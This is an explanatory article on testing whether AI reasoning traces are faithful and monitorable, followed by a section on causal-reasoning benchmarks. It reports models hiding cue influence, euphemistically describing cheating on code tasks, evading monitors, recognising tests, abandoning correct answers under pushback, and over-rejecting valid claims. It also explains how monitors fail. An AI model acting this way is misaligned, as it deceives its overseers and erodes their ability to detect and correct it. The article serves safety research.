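The split also makes real effects harder to detect. In the example above, the effect is 2.6 standard errors with all 30 runs. If the selection set contains 9 cued answers with the cue and 4 without it, the effect in that set is 1.8 standard errors, so the question fails.

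OpenAI had a practical reason for the change. One of its tests uses a prompt that leads models to give wrong answers on purpose, and the monitorability score measures how well a reader of the trace can detect this. The score seemed to fall late in a training run, but manual checks suggested that the model had mostly stopped giving wrong answers on purpose and was making ordinary mistakes, so there was little left to detect. From about step 600 of the run, fewer than 10% of the problems passed cross-fit filtering, and in that case OpenAI's rules call for no score. The method prevents chance effects from causing false alarms, but it leaves even fewer questions, and those are the ones where the cue works best.

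### What counts as a mention

The two methods in Young's table agree poorly partly because they measure different things. Claude had to decide whether the trace depended on the cue to reach its answer. The other method first searched for key phrases such as "professor" and counted any match as a mention, and three other models judged only the remaining traces. Suppose a model notes the professor's opinion in its trace, says it will check independently, and then argues for the professor's answer. The keyword search would count this as a mention, but Claude might decide that the trace didn't depend on the cue. On the professor cue, 97% of traces passed the keyword method and 54% passed Claude's.

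The choice of classifier also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 with the keyword method and seventh with Claude. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compares three classifiers on these cases and concludes that faithfulness is not an objective property that a single number can capture. That conclusion is too strong, because much of the disagreement arises because the classifiers define a mention differently. But the three judge models could also miss mentions, since they saw only 4,000 characters of each trace, perhaps a quarter of a typical trace from OLMo 3 7B. Young had no human labels to check them against.

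FACE-Eval's results are less sensitive to the choice of judge. For every model, GPT-5.6 Luna found more stated decisions than the main judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, but the differences between messages and tools, and between summaries and raw material, remained. But both judges used the same instructions, so they could make the same mistake. A tester can avoid some of these problems by recording separately whether the trace mentions the cue and whether it describes the cue as affecting the answer, and by having people check a sample of each.

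### Influence that a trace may reasonably leave out

Even a perfect judge can't decide whether a cue deserved a mention. No trace can list everything that affected an answer. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies large numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but a reader who knows this fact can follow it. Likewise, a cue might draw the model's attention to an option that the model then supports with a sound argument, which a reader can follow without knowing about the cue.

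This defence is weaker for the cues in these tests, because they mostly point to wrong answers. A doctor who changed a diagnosis after a professor's remark and wrote only about the symptoms would leave out something colleagues need to know. Whether a cue is helpful or harmful seems to strongly affect how often a model mentions it. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful cues but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test that uses only misleading cues may therefore be a poor guide to how a model reports helpful ones.

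A model may also have to write about a cue to use it. For example, a cue might give the position of the right option as the remainder when 17 × 23 is divided by 4, and the model may need the trace to work out that this is 3. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested such cues on eleven models. When models needed the trace to decode a cue, they rarely followed it without mentioning it. In tests where nothing told them to hide the cue, they also tended to write about cues they could have decoded without the trace. Results from simple cues, which a model can use without writing anything down, may therefore be too pessimistic for tasks that need long reasoning.

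In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) took traces that did not mention the cue and replaced each with three dots. If the answer changed, they counted the trace as faithful because it had affected the answer. They conclude that omitting the cue does not by itself prove a trace unfaithful. But a trace can affect the answer and still mislead the reader. For example, a cue may lead a model to write a one-sided argument for 50%, which then leads it to choose 50%. Deleting the argument would change the answer, even though the trace never revealed why the argument was one-sided.

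### Cutting and editing the trace

The dots come from a different kind of experiment, which changes the trace instead of the prompt. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut off a model's traces after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. If the answer is the same after one sentence as after all of them, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest. Their truncation score is roughly the average share of cuts after which the answer differed from the original one:

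| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Truncation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic problems | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The model relied on its traces most in algebra, where it did badly without them. On the logic problems, the traces often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. A low score on easy questions does not mean the trace is false, since a person who knows the answer at once can still explain it correctly.

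Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into reasoning traces. In one trace, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, which makes 7.2% of the population. Another model changed the 24% to 20%, and the tested model continued from there, arrived at 6% and chose a different option. This shows that it used the altered sentence. An unchanged answer would have been ambiguous, because the model might have ignored the trace or corrected the mistake.

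Two further edits tested whether traces help in ways a reader can't see. Replacing the trace with strings of dots of various lengths did not raise accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Rewording the trace hardly changed accuracy, so the model was probably not hiding information in its choice of words. These results come from a 2023 model whose traces averaged four sentences, and they may not hold for models trained to reason at length. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a smaller model, with 13 billion weights, more often than those of one with 175 billion.

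*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a thought into the trace, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer, and tests whether the model later discloses that it followed the thought. As the title indicates, the inserted thoughts affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this. A trace can therefore influence an answer even when the model's later account of that answer is false.

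Wang and colleagues checked whether truncation can identify BonaFide's unfaithful traces. Its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance, partly because truncation measures whether the answer depends on the trace, while BonaFide's labels record whether the trace acknowledges the cue. The comparison was also unfair to truncation because they fed the finished traces to two small models rather than to the models that had written them.

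The same limitation affects their own detector, which uses the internal states of the small models. It averaged 85% to 88% accuracy across faithful and unfaithful traces, compared with 50% for guessing. But those states come from one model processing another's text, so the detector may be detecting whether the text mentions the cue rather than how the original model reached its answer.

### Separating the cue from the trace

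Planting a cue shows that it affected the answers, and cutting the trace shows whether the answer depended on the text. A tester can combine the two by taking a trace that the model wrote under the influence of a cue and removing the cue, the trace or both. The sentence that states the final answer has to go too, because the model could simply copy it. For the patient, the results might be:

| | Prompt with the professor's opinion | Prompt without it |
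|---|---|---|
| With the original trace | 50% | 50% |
| Without any trace | 33% | 33% |

Here the trace is enough to produce an answer of 50%, and the professor's opinion alone is not. The opinion must therefore have changed the answer by changing the trace. If the trace never mentions the professor, the model still relied on the argument in it, but the trace doesn't show where that argument came from. If the answer were 50% whenever the prompt included the opinion and 33% whenever it didn't, the trace would have made no difference.

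Even then, the experiment shows only which inputs change the answer, and many different computations inside the network could produce the same four results. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that, without a separate way to observe the model's internal reasoning, their own tests can rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness but cannot confirm that a trace is faithful.

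## Measuring what a reader can detect from written reasoning

A reader of a trace usually has a particular question. The patient's doctor might want to know whether the professor's opinion led the model to 50%, and doesn't need an account of every step. Monitorability is how reliably a reader can answer such a question from the trace. Guan and colleagues describe two ways it can fail. The trace may omit the relevant information, which is a failure of faithfulness, or the reader may be unable to understand that information, which is a failure of legibility.

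In these three invented traces, the professor's opinion changed the model's answer from 33% to 50%:

| Trace | Does it report the decisive factor? | Is it easy to read? | Can the doctor detect the professor's influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Her weight, blood pressure and family history point to a very high risk, so 50%." | No | Yes | No |
| "pts16 33 but prof 50 >> ovr, D fin" | Yes | No | Only by deciphering it |
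| "The professor says 50%, so I'll go with that." | Yes, but it omits the 33% | Yes | Yes |

Whether a trace is monitorable depends on the question and the reader. The third trace, for example, is an incomplete record, but the doctor can find the answer to their question in it. It would not help a doctor who wanted to know whether the model had counted the mother's diabetes.

### Why measure monitorability instead of faithfulness

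OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is whoever reads the trace, usually a second model. Guan and colleagues prefer this measure to complete faithfulness, which is more than a safety check needs and is difficult or impossible to measure. The limits of Lanham and colleagues' experiments illustrate that difficulty. A tester can measure monitorability just by comparing the monitor's verdict with something the tester already knows.

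*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) similarly considers only whether a monitor can tell which key factors influenced the answer.

One objection is that success at detecting known problems is little evidence that a reader could detect problems nobody has anticipated. OpenAI partly agrees. Each of its tests covers one aspect of a model's reasoning, and many others remain untested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that how well such measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question. A completely faithful trace would avoid the problem, because readers could also use it to answer questions nobody had thought to ask. But existing faithfulness tests have the same weakness, since a planted-cue experiment only tests whether the trace reports that cue. Anyone who quotes a monitorability score should therefore name the behaviours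 it covers.

### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations with 24 task environments. In each, one model performs a task, and the monitor answers a question about what that model did. There are three types:

| Type | How the tester knows the right answer | Example of a question for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A controlled change to the prompt changes how often the model gives an answer | Did the hint influence the answer? |
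| Process | Experts have listed the few ways to solve the problem | Which theorem did the model use? |
| Outcome property | The tester can check the model's output | Did the model cheat to pass the tests of its program? |

All three ways of establishing the truth have weaknesses. In an intervention test, as with planted cues, the tester can estimate what share of the hinted answers is due to the hint, but not which answers. The monitor therefore gets full marks for detection if it flags at least that share, even if it flags the wrong answers. In a process test, the model may find a valid solution that the experts missed. In an outcome test, the tester may count every solution to a supposedly impossible programming task as cheating, even if the model has found an honest one. A monitor that correctly judges that solution to be honest then loses marks.

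The tester also decides what the monitor sees: only the trace, only the model's actions and outputs, or everything. When OpenAI had different models monitor GPT-5 Thinking, monitors generally did better when they were more capable or reasoned for longer. A comparison between two models therefore needs the same monitor for both, because a better monitor could hide a decline in how much a reader can learn from the traces.

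### The score and what it leaves out

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. OpenAI multiplies them:

score = TPR · TNR

If the monitor flags 80 of 100 traces from runs in which the model cheated (a TPR of 0.80) and clears 95 of 100 traces from honest runs (a TNR of 0.95), the score is 0.80 · 0.95 = 0.76. OpenAI calls this g-mean² because it is the square of the two rates' geometric mean. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 but a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags half the traces at random scores 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, so a score of 0.25 is no evidence that the monitor can detect cheating from the trace.

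The score also doesn't reflect how common the behaviour is, which affects how useful an alarm is. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 runs. A monitor with the rates above catches 80 of them and raises 495 false alarms, so 14% of its alarms are genuine. A monitor with the two rates swapped also scores 0.76, but it catches 95 cases and raises 1,980 false alarms, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are genuine. A tester should report both rates alongside the product.

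### Longer reasoning and access to the trace

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Its comparison included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, all of which gave access to their full traces. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect sycophancy.

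Monitors that read the trace did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, improved detection further. Most of that improvement came from the new trace the model wrote before replying, so testers who use this method should keep that trace as well as the reply. OpenAI calls these results preliminary because it tried only a few kinds of question.

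More text does not always help the monitor, though. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on a security simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation (a TPR of 0.81). When it also received the full traces, it missed 51% (a TPR of 0.49). A plausible explanation in the trace may have made the violations look acceptable, but the cause and the number of records are unknown. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

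The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes monitoring in its *Issue Brief* (2026) as most effective against harms that require complex reasoning. The tests in which models had to decode a cue in writing support this. But "Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary" reports failures in cases where the model can't reach its answer without written reasoning. One possible reason is that a model may need to write out an argument without needing to mention what prompted it, as in the earlier example of the one-sided argument for 50%.

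### Reinforcement learning and model size

Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large training runs and changed little afterwards. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which tracks the same score during the training of two models, also presents greater monitorability as a by-product of reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledges that two runs at one company cannot rule out a decline in longer runs. It gives three reasons why reinforcement learning might make traces less informative. A limit on length rewards models for writing less. A model may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that often end in low-reward answers, even if nobody grades the trace. The wording may also drift at random during training.

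A larger network does more computation for each token, so it may be able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To test the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of about 100. It then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming, and compared their monitorability at equal ability.

In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A developer could therefore choose the smaller model and accept slightly less ability and more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, perhaps by chance. The ability tests also covered the same subjects as the training,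 so the trade-off could differ on unfamiliar tasks.

### Checking whether the trace lists every factor

A trace can mention a planted cue and still omit most of what a reader needs. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines two measures. Faithfulness is whether the trace acknowledges the cue. Verbosity is how completely a trace written without the cue lists the factors needed to solve the task, so a long trace can still have low verbosity.

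Verbosity measures how many of the factors needed for a task appear in the trace. Several strong models list the factors, Claude Sonnet 4 merges the lists, and a smaller model checks which factors the trace mentions. For the patient, the list might contain her age, body mass index, waist, blood-pressure tablets and mother's diabetes. If a trace covers only the first four and gives a total of 16, it mentions 80% of the factors. Those four add up to 11, so a reader who knows the questionnaire could still work out that the model had counted 5 points for the mother's diabetes. The trace scores lower on verbosity, but it remains monitorable for whether the model used the mother's diabetes.

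The combined scores varied considerably between models:

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 68.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 67.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, which is not a reasoning model | 42.2% |

These models are now old, but researchers could use the method with newer ones. It has two weaknesses. Other models write the list of factors, so a trace with an unusual solution may lose marks for omitting steps that the solution did not need. A model could also mention every factor but ignore half of them when it chooses its answer.

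Meek and colleagues also score the cases in which the model kept its correct answer despite a misleading cue, which made up 67% to 76% of the total. Many traces in these cases did not mention the cue either. They treat this omission as hidden unfaithfulness, but if the cue had no effect on the answer, the trace had no influence to report. These cases do show whether a model tends to mention what it was told, which is useful to know but differs from faithfulness.

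### Traces that are hard to read

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not reward readable traces. But training traces to read well is risky, because a model could learn to write a presentable account that no longer matches what it does. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers, other things being equal, not to train traces to "look nice". It adds that developers might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its traces much less legible.

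When a monitor misses something in a garbled trace, the information may be missing or only hard to understand. The tester can check by giving the same trace to a stronger monitor. If that monitor detects the behaviour at the same false-alarm rate, the information was there and the first monitor could not read it. If both fail, the result is ambiguous, because a still better monitor might succeed.

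A further experiment can show whether the model needs the garbled passages. The tester deletes them and has the model answer from what remains, then repeats the test with readable passages of the same length deleted instead. If accuracy falls more without the garbled text, that text was contributing to the answer, and a monitor that skips it will miss part of the reasoning. If deleting the garbled text doesn't change accuracy, it may be harmless clutter.

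Loss of legibility can also be subtle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models can pass programming tasks only by getting around a constraint. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround openly as bypassing the constraint, while GPT-6 Astra often described it as ordinary restructuring of the code. Each sentence was readable, but the cheating was harder for the monitor to recognise in Astra's reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the difference on short traces to the monitor's threshold for separating cheating from normal work, and some of it to Astra's mildly euphemistic wording. It does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

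### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The same document, which OpenAI published with the model in September 2026, reports that monitorability fell substantially. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, which read both its own traces and Astra's. This could favour Sol if models find their own style of reasoning easier to follow. Averaged over the tests, the results were:

| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
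|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for longer traces |
| Trace, actions and outputs | Significantly lower at most lengths |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |

At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test, mostly because it wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests. The comparison at equal effort is more relevant to someone monitoring the model in use, because an empty trace contains nothing to read. The comparison at equal length shows whether the traces Astra does write are as informative as Sol's.

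Long traces do not always reveal what influenced a model's answer. One set of health questions tests how much a patient's opinion influences the answers. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even its long traces gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. A user who read only the final answers would therefore have learned more about the opinion's influence from Astra than from Sol, although a monitor that read only the traces would have learned less.

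Some of the differences between the models came from errors in the tests. In a test of whether a model asks for consent before it acts, Astra's advantage on actions and outputs at medium effort came mostly from two violations by Sol that the monitor missed. OpenAI reports results for outcome tests with as few as three positive cases, where one more miss lowers the TPR by 33 percentage points.

OpenAI is still investigating the causes. With reasoning switched off, Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models, so it depends less on written reasoning. It was also better at controlling the properties of its reasoning trace, an ability that grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the traces, and quite confident that changes to the network's architecture did not cause the greater control.

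In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how much models can do without a reasoning trace and how well they can control the trace. Models that predicted text better after pretraining could do more without a trace, as could models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the trace. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale up. This is less reassuring than the results from December 2025, when two training runs had shown no material decline in monitorability.

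GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded its monitors in tests that instruct models to escape detection. Its successor was better at this in some tests, according to the OpenAI summary that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

OpenAI released Astra partly because alignment tests suggested that it follows safety restrictions more often than Sol does. OpenAI also expects a monitor to recognise many highly destructive actions without reading the model's written reasoning. Deliberately poor work is harder to catch that way, because it can look the same as an honest failure.

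Better behaviour does not necessarily make up for weaker monitoring. If a model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor misses 20% of the cases, 20 go unnoticed. The same number go unnoticed if its successor misbehaves 50 times and the monitor misses 40%. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks. The lower count could reflect less misbehaviour or a monitor that missed more of it.

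### Publishing and checking the scores

Researchers from several AI developers and other organisations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that monitorability may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in their model documentation where appropriate, and use the scores when choosing training methods, data and architectures.

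In April 2026, OpenAI promised to report such results for future leading reasoning models as long as trace monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. It added scores to the documentation of several earlier models and released most of its datasets and code for computing the score. Others have begun to use the method. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies it, including cross-fit filtering, to the Beam model. On the process tests, Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size.

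The Beam report used GLM-5.3-Flash partly because its full traces are available. Outsiders cannot see the full traces of many other models, so it is hard for them to repeat a developer's test. The Frontier Model Forum does not recommend publishing traces, because developers might feel pressure to polish them. OpenAI trained the models in its comparison, designed the suite and supplied the monitor. It had little to gain from reporting a decline, so the Astra result is more credible than a favourable one would have been, but an outside check would still be valuable.

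Such checks have been limited so far. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to use only OpenAI's models to process full traces, and the institute objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, on terms that Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

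Outside assessors will also have to deal with models that recognise tests. Exame reports that OpenAI measured how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of sampled sessions from real programming work. If a model reasons differently when it suspects a test, its score may not reflect how much a monitor could detect in ordinary use.

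## Testing causal conclusions drawn from a written description

The patient from the first section wanted to know whether stopping her blood-pressure tablets would lower her risk of diabetes. The questionnaire could not tell her, because it only predicts who will fall ill. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question, which for the tablets look like this:

| Level | Question | Notation |
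|---|---|---|
| Association | How common is diabetes among people who take the tablets? | P(ill \| tablets) |
| Intervention | How common would diabetes be if doctors gave everyone the tablets? | P(ill \| do(tablets)) |
| Counterfactual | A woman took the tablets and developed diabetes. Would she have stayed healthy without them? | P(healthy without tablets \| tablets, ill) |

The "do" marks an intervention, which sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes.

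Suppose medical records show that 30% of people who take a certain tablet have diabetes, compared with 10% of everyone else. These records fit two explanations. The tablet may cause the extra cases, in which case withdrawing it would bring the 30% down to 10%. Or the tablet may have no effect on diabetes, and excess weight may lead to both the prescription and the disease, in which case withdrawing the tablet would leave the rate at 30%.

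An experiment would answer the intervention question, but it may not answer the counterfactual one. Suppose half of the people on the tablets in a trial fall ill, and so do half of those on a placebo. The tablets may affect nobody, in which case a woman who took them and fell ill would have fallen ill anyway. Or they may cause the illness in half of the people and prevent it in the other half, in which case she would have stayed healthy without them.

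In 2022, Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this, called the causal hierarchy theorem. As Plečko and colleagues summarise it, observed frequencies do not determine the answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals without added causal assumptions.

The levels classify questions by the knowledge needed to answer them, rather than by the difficulty of the calculation. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a complete causal model, including every arrow and probability, so the answers to all three kinds of question can be calculated. Association questions then usually take more work than intervention questions, because reasoning back from an effect to its causes is harder than fixing a value. A test that supplies this much information mostly measures the ability to calculate.

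### Remembering causes and inferring them

When a model outputs that smoking causes lung cancer, it may be repeating a claim found on many pages. The answer therefore doesn't show that the model could infer a cause nobody has written about.

A tester can separate memory from reasoning by choosing cases where they lead to different answers. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, had models write roughly 2,500 short stories from known chains of causes. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier, which improves her thinking. A model asked whether the job led to happiness in the story should say yes. GPT-4o did well on stories that agreed with common knowledge and poorly on those that contradicted it. It also did worse when a story mentioned effects before their causes.

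The stories were clear enough that graduate students reconstructed the right chain from more than 98% of a sample of 150. GPT-4o could follow them too. When it listed all the causal links and a program read the answer off that list, accuracy on the stories told backwards was about 50% higher and matched accuracy on the others. The gain disappeared when GPT-4o was given both the list and the story. The models tested date from 2024. The stories state every cause outright, so the test measures reading rather than inference from correlations.

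Invented variables go further. If the question concerns A, B and C, there are no facts about them to remember.

### Working a Corr2Cause problem

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark of such problems. In a typical problem, A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The three form a closed system, so there are no hidden common causes. The question is whether A causes C.

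1. A and B are independent, so there is no arrow between them.
2. The correlation between A and C can't come from B, which has no link to A, or from a hidden cause. An arrow must therefore connect A and C directly. The same goes for B and C.
3. Two arrows can point in four combinations: A → C → B, A ← C ← B, A ← C → B and A → C ← B. Under the first three, A and B would correlate. Only A → C ← B leaves them independent.

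A and B both cause C. For example, a bell might ring whenever two coins both show heads. The coins are independent of each other, but each correlates with the bell.

The argument also needs the assumption, which Jin and colleagues make, that influences do not cancel out. If the bell rang whenever the coins matched, knowing how one coin landed would leave the chance of a ring at 50%. Neither coin would correlate with the bell, although both would cause it to ring.

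Small changes to the description can make the answer undetermined:

| Description | What fits it | Does A cause C? |
|---|---|---|
| As above | A → C ← B | Yes |
| As above, plus "unmeasured variables may influence A, B and C" | A → C ← B, or a hidden cause of both A and C | Undetermined |
| All three correlate, but A and B are independent once C is known; no hidden causes | A → C → B, A ← C ← B or A ← C → B | Undetermined |

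Even with hidden causes, we can still conclude from the second row that C does not cause A. If it did, whatever links B to C would also make B correlate with A.

Corr2Cause counts a claim as valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the description. The correct answer is therefore "no" both when a claim is false and when it is undetermined, so the benchmark can't show whether a model can distinguish these two cases.

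### Scores on Corr2Cause

The benchmark has 207,972 problems with two to six variables, and the answer is "yes" in about 19% of them. Because "no" is so common, Jin and colleagues rely on an F1 score for the "yes" answers:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the valid claims that it finds. On the test set, the results in 2023 were:

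| Answers from | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A program that always answers "no" | 84.8% | 0 |
| A program that always answers "yes" | 15.2% | 26.4 |
| GPT-4 | 64.6% | 29.1 |
| BART MNLI, the best of 17 models | 78.5% | 33.4 |

Jin and colleagues compare the models with random guessing, which scored 20.4. Always answering "yes" is a stricter comparison, and GPT-4 barely beat it.

Models fine-tuned on the benchmark scored well on it, but they had learned much of its phrasing along with whatever they had learned about causes. RoBERTa, a small language model, scored 94.7 after fine-tuning, but only 55.5 when the claims were reworded and 67.9 when the variables were called Z, Y and X instead of A, B and C. With the same two changes, a fine-tuned GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 65.0 and 47.0 respectively.

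Reasoning models have done better, but how much better depends on the help they get. Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025), in *Structured Thinking Matters*, had Qwen3-32B turn the listed correlations into a graph before it answered. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, put a standard procedure, the PC algorithm, in the prompt. The procedure is much like the steps above. It removes the links between independent variables, finds arrows that must meet, orients the others where possible, and checks the claim against every graph that remains.

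| Model | Help | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Draws a graph first | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algorithm in one prompt | 64.6 |
| o3-mini | Algorithm in one prompt | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algorithm in four separate prompts | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | Algorithm in four separate prompts | 83.8 |

Qwen3's accuracy stayed at about 78% with and without the graph, but the share of valid claims it found rose from 34% to 66%, an improvement that accuracy alone does not show.

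The scores in the lower rows measure how well a model carries out a procedure it has been given. They are a poor guide to whether it would spot a bad inference in ordinary use, where nobody supplies the procedure. There is little recent evidence of how well models do without one. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reports an F1 of 34.2 for GLM-5.1, a newer open model, without help. But that figure is an average over six types of causal relation, and the paper reports 7,524 test problems instead of the original 1,162, so the result isn't comparable with the others.

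They also extend the benchmark to graphs with 7 to 24 variables. In this version, the right answer is always "no", so a program that rejects every claim would score 100%, compared with the 83% they report for their best system.

### When invented names are not enough

CLadder, a 2023 program that generates yes-or-no questions, covers all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a causal graph and some probabilities. Recent reasoning models regularly get more than 90% right, but this is weak evidence that they reason causally. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026), a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, got 87% right after being trained on surface features of the questions.

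The classifier could do this because the generator leaves patterns in its questions. Many intervention questions give the outcome's probability without the treatment and then with it, and ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing those two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, even if the question also contains five other numbers and a graph that should affect the answer.

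Clarke and colleagues then deleted the graph and the background conditions, so the answers could no longer be derived. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with similar questions.

They think the models most likely learned the patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. Four open models that had probably not seen CLadder started with accuracies between 52% and 64%, and all exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 examples. This result makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove that the leading models saw the data. A model might also assume a typical graph when the question leaves it out. Either way, a high CLadder score is poor evidence of causal reasoning.

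CLadder tested models with nonsense words in place of ordinary nouns, and the scores hardly changed. This result doesn't rule out the shortcut, which uses the numbers and the phrasing and so works just as well with nonsense words. Invented names stop a model from recalling facts about smoking, but it can still recall how a benchmark phrases its questions. A tester should therefore also reword the questions and include versions with essential information missing, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

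### CausalT5k

CausalT5k, the benchmark by Geng and colleagues, has 5,147 cases, most of them about interventions. The invalid claims in its short stories fall into ten types of trap:

| Family | Traps |
|---|---|
| Selection | An unrepresentative sample; looking only at survivors; healthier people choosing a treatment; extreme results that return to normal by themselves |
| Groups and base rates | Applying a group's pattern to individuals; ignoring how common something is |
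| Confounding | A common cause; a trend that reverses within subgroups |
| Direction | Mistaking an effect for a cause; assuming that whatever came first was the cause |

The valid claims rest on one of eight designs, such as a randomised trial, a lottery among applicants, or a comparison of people just above and just below a cutoff. Without these, a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. On a balanced set of 100 simpler cases, the results were:

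| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 96% | 68% |

Claude Haiku 3.5's main problem was that it was too reluctant to accept causal claims, and it rejected most of the valid ones. Its total score shows only that it performed poorly. A user who asked it about a sound clinical trial would often be told that the trial proves nothing.

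GPT-5.2 and GPT-3.5 tie here, but they behave differently when someone disagrees with them. In 304 further cases, Geng and colleagues challenged each model's answer and recorded whether it changed its mind:

| Model | Right at first | Right at the end | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
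| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 81.6% | 20.7% | 75.8% | 5.4% |

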